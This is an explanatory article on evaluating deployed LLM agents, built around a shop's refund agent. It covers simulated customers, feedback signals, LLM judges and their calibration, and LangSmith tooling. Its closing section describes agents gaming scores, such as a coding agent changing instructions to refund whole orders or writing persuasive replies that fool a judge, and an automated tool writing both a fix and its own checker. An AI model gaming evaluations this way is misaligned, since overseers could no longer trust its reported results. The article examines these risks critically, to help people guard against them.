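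Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. That is more than the six-point gain in the shop's example, so the developer should at least use the same simulator for both versions. Even then, the simulator might favour one of them. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately introduced this kind of bias, and none of the three sets of checks it examined detected it.

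According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated customer can also leak information or end the conversation early without changing the agent's score, so someone still has to read the transcripts. The shop can easily use simulated customers to find out that new instructions break refunds that take several messages, but a high pass rate with them is only weak evidence that real customers will get the right amount.

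## How are agents judged once people are using them?

Once the shop releases its refund agent, customers send requests for which nobody has written down the right answers. Chase (2026), in *Agent observability needs feedback to power learning*, points out that a trace shows what an agent did but not whether it did it well. For example, an agent might finish a task without an error but take 40 steps when six would have been enough. The developer therefore also needs feedback, meaning any signal of whether the recorded behaviour was good. Chase recommends storing feedback with the run, trace or thread it concerns, so that the developer can compare good traces with bad ones.

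### Where feedback comes from

Chase lists four sources of feedback. Direct ratings, such as a thumbs up or a written correction, are easy to understand but rare. He told a Sequoia Capital audience that "no one really does that". The few customers who do may also mislead the developer, since someone refunded $75 for $60 headphones has good reason to click thumbs up.

Indirect signals come from what people do next, such as when the customer reopens the ticket or a programmer deletes code an agent wrote. Chase considers these signals noisier than ratings but much more plentiful. A customer may reopen a ticket because the bank was slow, while another whose refund the agent wrongly refused may just give up. Some outcomes are also hard to match with traces. According to LangChain's *The Agent Lake*, several conversations with a coding agent may contribute to one change in a program, and one conversation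 may lead to several changes.

Fixed rules are cheap to run on every trace, and Chase thinks developers underrate them. He cites reports that Claude Code detected frustrated users with a simple text search for phrases such as "this sucks". The shop could flag every refund above the price of the most expensive item in the order. That rule would catch the $75 payment, but it would also flag correct refunds to customers with two broken items and miss any fault the developer hadn't thought of.

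The remaining source is an LLM-as-judge, a language model instructed to grade outputs or traces. It can identify which item was broken from the customer's message, which a simple rule can't do reliably. Chase says judges are imperfect and need calibration, but can grade far more traces than people.

### Scoring live traces

Online evaluation means scoring an agent's traces from live use. There is usually no reference answer, so a judge checking a refund has to work out the right one from the customer's message, the order record and the shop's rules. If the order database lists the wrong price, the judge will probably accept it, just as the agent did.

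LangChain's *Online evaluations* describes how to set this up in LangSmith. The developer writes the judge's instructions, limits it to relevant traces, such as those where the agent called the refund tool, and chooses what fraction to score. At a sampling rate of 0.1, LangSmith scores about 1,000 of 10,000 traces. That sample is large enough to estimate the judge's overall pass rate to within about three percentage points, but it leaves out about nine-tenths of any rare failures.

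The developer samples mainly to save money. LangSmith can also cap an evaluator's weekly spending, but an evaluator that reaches the cap stops until Monday or until someone raises the limit, so a busy weekend might go unscored. LangSmith now also supports cheaper "decision models", which return a probability, a score or a choice from a list.

Some faults appear only over a whole conversation. LangChain's *Improve agent quality with Insights Agent and Multi-turn Evals, now in LangSmith* (2025) introduced judges that run after a conversation ends. Such a judge could detect that the agent refunded the same headphones twice.

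LangSmith can also alert the developer when the error rate, average response time or average feedback score crosses a threshold. LangChain's *LangSmith Alerts* says that LangSmith calculates these over windows of five or 15 minutes. In an example from LangChain, the alert goes off when more than 5% of runs in five minutes end in errors. Such short windows suit busy services better than small ones. A shop that receives 1,000 messages a day gets about ten every 15 minutes, so one failed message would exceed a 5% threshold. If the shop scored only a tenth of its traces, the average feedback score in each window would typically come from a single trace. LangSmith can show the developer when an alert would have gone off in the past, which should reveal this problem.

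Traces that need human review go into a list called an annotation queue. According to LangChain's *Annotation queues*, a rule can automatically add traces with errors or low user scores. The developer writes a rubric and decides how many people must review each trace. Reviewers can also compare two outputs side by side and choose the better one.

The shop should add some randomly chosen traces to the queue as well. If people review only the traces that the judge or a customer has marked as bad, nobody will find out what the judge is missing. Reviewers should also grade a trace before they see the judge's score, because the score could sway them.

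### A stand-in for human judgement

In its 2023 launch post, LangChain said it was "extremely bullish" about evaluation by language models over the long term. It acknowledged that critics found this conceptually shaky and expensive, but said that leading laboratories had produced compelling evidence for the approach and that costs would fall. LangChain didn't identify the evidence.

Chase described the method more cautiously in his early 2026 podcast interview with Sequoia Capital. He called a judge a proxy for human judgement and said that if its scores don't match what people would say, "your grader's just bad". LangChain's *How to Calibrate LLM-as-a-Judge with Human Corrections* concedes that developers who wrote rubrics and hoped the scores would be reliable were disappointed.

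LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) presented a tool for closing this gap. The developer of the refund agent would use it as follows:

1. Choose a criterion, such as "the refund covers only the items that the customer reported as damaged".
2. Collect examples of the agent's work, both good and bad.
3. Have people grade them. These grades become the standard for testing the judge.
4. Write the judge's instructions, run it on the same examples, and look at its alignment score and the cases where it disagreed with the people.
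5. Revise the instructions and run the judge again. If it keeps passing overpayments, the developer might add that a refund for an undamaged item is always a failure.

LangChain's later guide recommends also showing the judge some human corrections as examples, because rewriting the instructions isn't enough by itself. The developer should test the judge on examples it hasn't seen, since otherwise it might score well by copying the answers. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests 30 to 50 human-rated examples and advises against trusting a judge until it consistently agrees with people. Databricks, which sells a tool for a similar procedure, advertises 30 to 50 percent better agreement with people after using it, in *Align LLM judges with human feedback*.

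A judge can have a high agreement score and still be useless. If 98% of the examples are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human graders 98% of the time but catches no bad refunds. The developer should therefore measure separately how often the judge passes good traces and how often it passes bad ones.

### What a judge's errors do to the numbers

Suppose people grade 20 good traces and 20 bad ones, and the judge passes 18 of the good ones (90%) and four of the bad ones (20%). In live use, it passes 76% of traces. If θ is the true share of good traces, then

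0.76 = 0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ)

θ = (0.76 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.80

The agent is therefore handling about 80% of requests properly, slightly more than the judge reports. This correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on live traces as on the graded ones. The rates are also uncertain. With only 20 bad examples, the 95% Wilson interval for the 20% figure runs from 8% to 42%, which would put the corrected estimate between 71% and 83%. Uncertainty about the 90% figure widens the range further.

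Finding individual failures is harder, particularly once the agent is quite good. Suppose the same judge scores 10,000 traces, of which only 2% are bad.

| | Judge passes | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good traces | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| Bad traces | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 8,860 | 1,140 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 1,140 flags are right, or 14%. The judge still saves reviewers a lot of work, because about one in seven flagged traces contains a bad refund, compared with one in 50 traces picked at random. But blocking every flagged refund would be a mistake, because the shop would hold up 980 correct refunds to stop 160 wrong ones.

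LangSmith can run a second evaluator on the traces that the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 226 flags would remain and 57% of them would be correct, but it would also discard 32 real failures. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because two models reading the same trace may make the same mistake. For example, the warehouse note might lead both to accept $75 as correct.

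### How well do judges agree?

In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) compared several judges on legal work. Chase is one of the authors, and others work at Harvey, a legal AI company that uses LangSmith. They had an agent complete 40 tasks in areas such as tax and company mergers, then asked each judge whether the results met each of 2,348 criteria. They used the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7, judging one criterion at a time, as the reference.

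GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, was far too lenient. It passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus had marked as failed when it judged them one at a time, and 34.7% when it judged all of a task's criteria in one call. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek V4 Flash were 10.7% and 15.6%. The researchers estimated that DeepSeek would cost 60 to 1,000 times less than the leading models.

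They then rewrote DeepSeek's instructions to make it check each part of a criterion separately. This reduced its wrongful passes only slightly, to 9.5% and 14.2%. They don't report testing the new instructions on tasks other than the ones they used to write them.

The study measures whether models agree with each other, because no lawyers supplied the reference verdicts. A mistake that GPT-5.5 and Opus share therefore counts as agreement. The results are useful to a team that already trusts Opus and wants a cheaper substitute, but they don't establish that Opus judges legal work as an experienced lawyer would.

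*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, from researchers at Stanford, found that judges became more accurate when they used finer scores, judged the same work repeatedly and considered each criterion separately. Repetition mainly helps with random errors and won't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for long or confident replies. A developer can test for such a bias by adding a polite but empty sentence to some graded replies and checking whether their scores rise.

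### Finding problems nobody thought to look for

A judge evaluates only what the developer specifies. In January 2026, Chase quoted a developer who knew of teams that recorded more than 100,000 traces a day and did "literally nothing" with them, because no one could read so many. To address this, LangChain offers Insights Agent, which sorts traces into groups and subgroups by what customers wanted or how the agent failed. Generating a report takes up to 15 minutes. The developer can restrict it to conversations with a thumbs down, or ask it to find frustrated customers first and then group their complaints.

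For the shop, one group might contain customers asking about damaged gift purchases, which the refund instructions don't mention. The developer should still open some of the traces, because a model chose the groups and may have put unrelated problems together. A failure that happened only twice might not form a group.

LangSmith Engine, which LangChain launched in May 2026, also proposes repairs. It looks for errors, low scores, complaints and unusual behaviour, and groups similar failures into one issue. In *Introducing LangSmith Engine*, Tannyhill (2026) gives the example of a support agent that tries to cancel subscriptions when customers are only asking about their options. Engine traces the fault to an ambiguous description of the cancellation tool and drafts a clearer one. It also proposes a new online evaluator for this failure and adds the failed conversations to the test dataset.

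According to LangChain's *Engine overview*, Engine never merges its own changes into a customer's code. It also learns from the issues developers dismiss. If the refund agent's developer kept dismissing reports of small overpayments, Engine would rank later ones lower but still list them.

In August, Saltzgaber and Tannyhill (2026) reported in *New in LangSmith Engine* that Engine had scanned over 60 million traces and found more than 20,000 issues. They said it had more than doubled its score on LangChain's internal test of finding problems, and that its fixes scored 25% better on public benchmarks. But they didn't say how many of the issues were real or how many fixes customers had accepted. At the time, Engine couldn't test its own fixes on a customer's dataset, but LangChain planned to add this next.

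In his Sequoia Capital talk, Chase said Engine is good at finding small, specific errors but doesn't find "the bigger directional things". If customers keep asking the refund agent about warranties, for example, the shop may need to give the agent a new data source, and Chase doubted that Engine could automate much of that work.

### Coding agents that read traces

Engine is a packaged version of what developers were already doing with coding agents. In the podcast interview, Chase described coding agents that download another agent's traces from LangSmith, work out what went wrong and edit that agent's code or prompt. At least for companies that build applications, he was "probably more bullish" on this than on reinforcement learning, which uses scores to retrain the model. He wanted a person to review each change because he thinks agents are most useful when they produce a first draft.

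This preference makes sense for the shop because the developer can read, test and undo a one-line change to the refund instructions, but nobody can review a retrained model that way.

LangChain's best-known evidence comes from its own coding agent. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, Trivedy (2026) reported that the agent's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more tasks. The team changed only the harness and kept GPT-5.2-Codex as the model. Agents read the traces of failed runs and suggested changes, which people could check. The coding agent often reread its own work, decided it looked fine and stopped, so the team added a reminder to run tests before finishing. They also added warnings about time limits and repeated edits to the same file.

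The gain is substantial, but it can't all be credited to reading traces, because the team also changed how much reasoning the model did. The agent scored 53.9% with maximum reasoning at every step, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down. Trivedy warned that changes can overfit to individual tasks, but didn't report a test on tasks the team kept aside. In the study by Wang and colleagues, automatic changes to a harness brought no average gain on new tasks.

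Another widely repeated figure instead measures how well a coding agent uses LangSmith. LangChain's *LangSmith CLI & Skills* (2026) reported that Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, passed 17% of LangChain's tests without the company's "skills" and 92% with them. Skills are instructions and scripts that a coding agent loads when it needs them. The tests covered basic LangSmith tasks, such as adding tracing or creating a dataset. Xu's *Evaluating Skills* (2026) describes one sample task, which was to turn the five most recent traces into a dataset and write an evaluator for it.

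The jump from 17% to 92% therefore shows that Claude Code uses LangSmith much better with LangChain's instructions, but not that it made anyone's agent better. The announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the number of runs. Xu reported a rise from 9% to 82% across LangChain and LangSmith tasks, and LangChain reported one from 25% to 95% for tasks with its open-source frameworks. All three comparisons showed a large effect, but LangChain wrote both the instructions and the tests.

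### Better scores without better work

In the conference talk *Improving Agents is a Data Mining Problem*, Trivedy (2026) warned that agents may raise their scores by exploiting the scoring procedure rather than by improving, so developers have to check why a score rose.

If the developer scores the refund agent by how many tickets stay closed, a coding agent might rewrite the refund agent's instructions to refund whole orders, since few customers complain about getting extra money. If a judge grades the replies, the new instructions might produce more confident explanations of the same wrong payments. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps whatever raises the score will keep these changes along with the real improvements.

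The earlier correction for the judge's errors can make the estimate less accurate if the judge's error rates have changed. Suppose the agent still handles 80% of requests properly, but its more persuasive replies raise the judge's pass rate on bad traces from 20% to 60%. The judge now passes 84% of all traces instead of 76%. If the developer corrects that figure with the old error rates, the estimate rises to 91%, even further from the true 80%. People therefore need to grade new traces, including some the judge passed, after each major change. The shop can also compare payments with the prices of the damaged items, which a persuasive reply can't change.

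Engine raises a related problem because it can propose both a fix and the evaluator that checks it. If Engine gets the refund policy wrong, both may contain the same mistake. A person currently has to approve the change, but Tannyhill wrote that LangChain is working towards letting Engine resolve well-understood kinds of issue without human review.

Lotte (2026), writing on behalf of Langfuse in *AI is eating AI engineering*, agreed that the industry is heading towards automatic improvement, but called it a mistake to hand over the whole process. Lotte argued that teams that automate so much that they can't vouch for the results will ship "agent slop". Langfuse competes with LangChain, but the warning also applies to Langfuse's own customers. A developer who approves 20 proposed changes a day without opening the traces behind them provides very little oversight.
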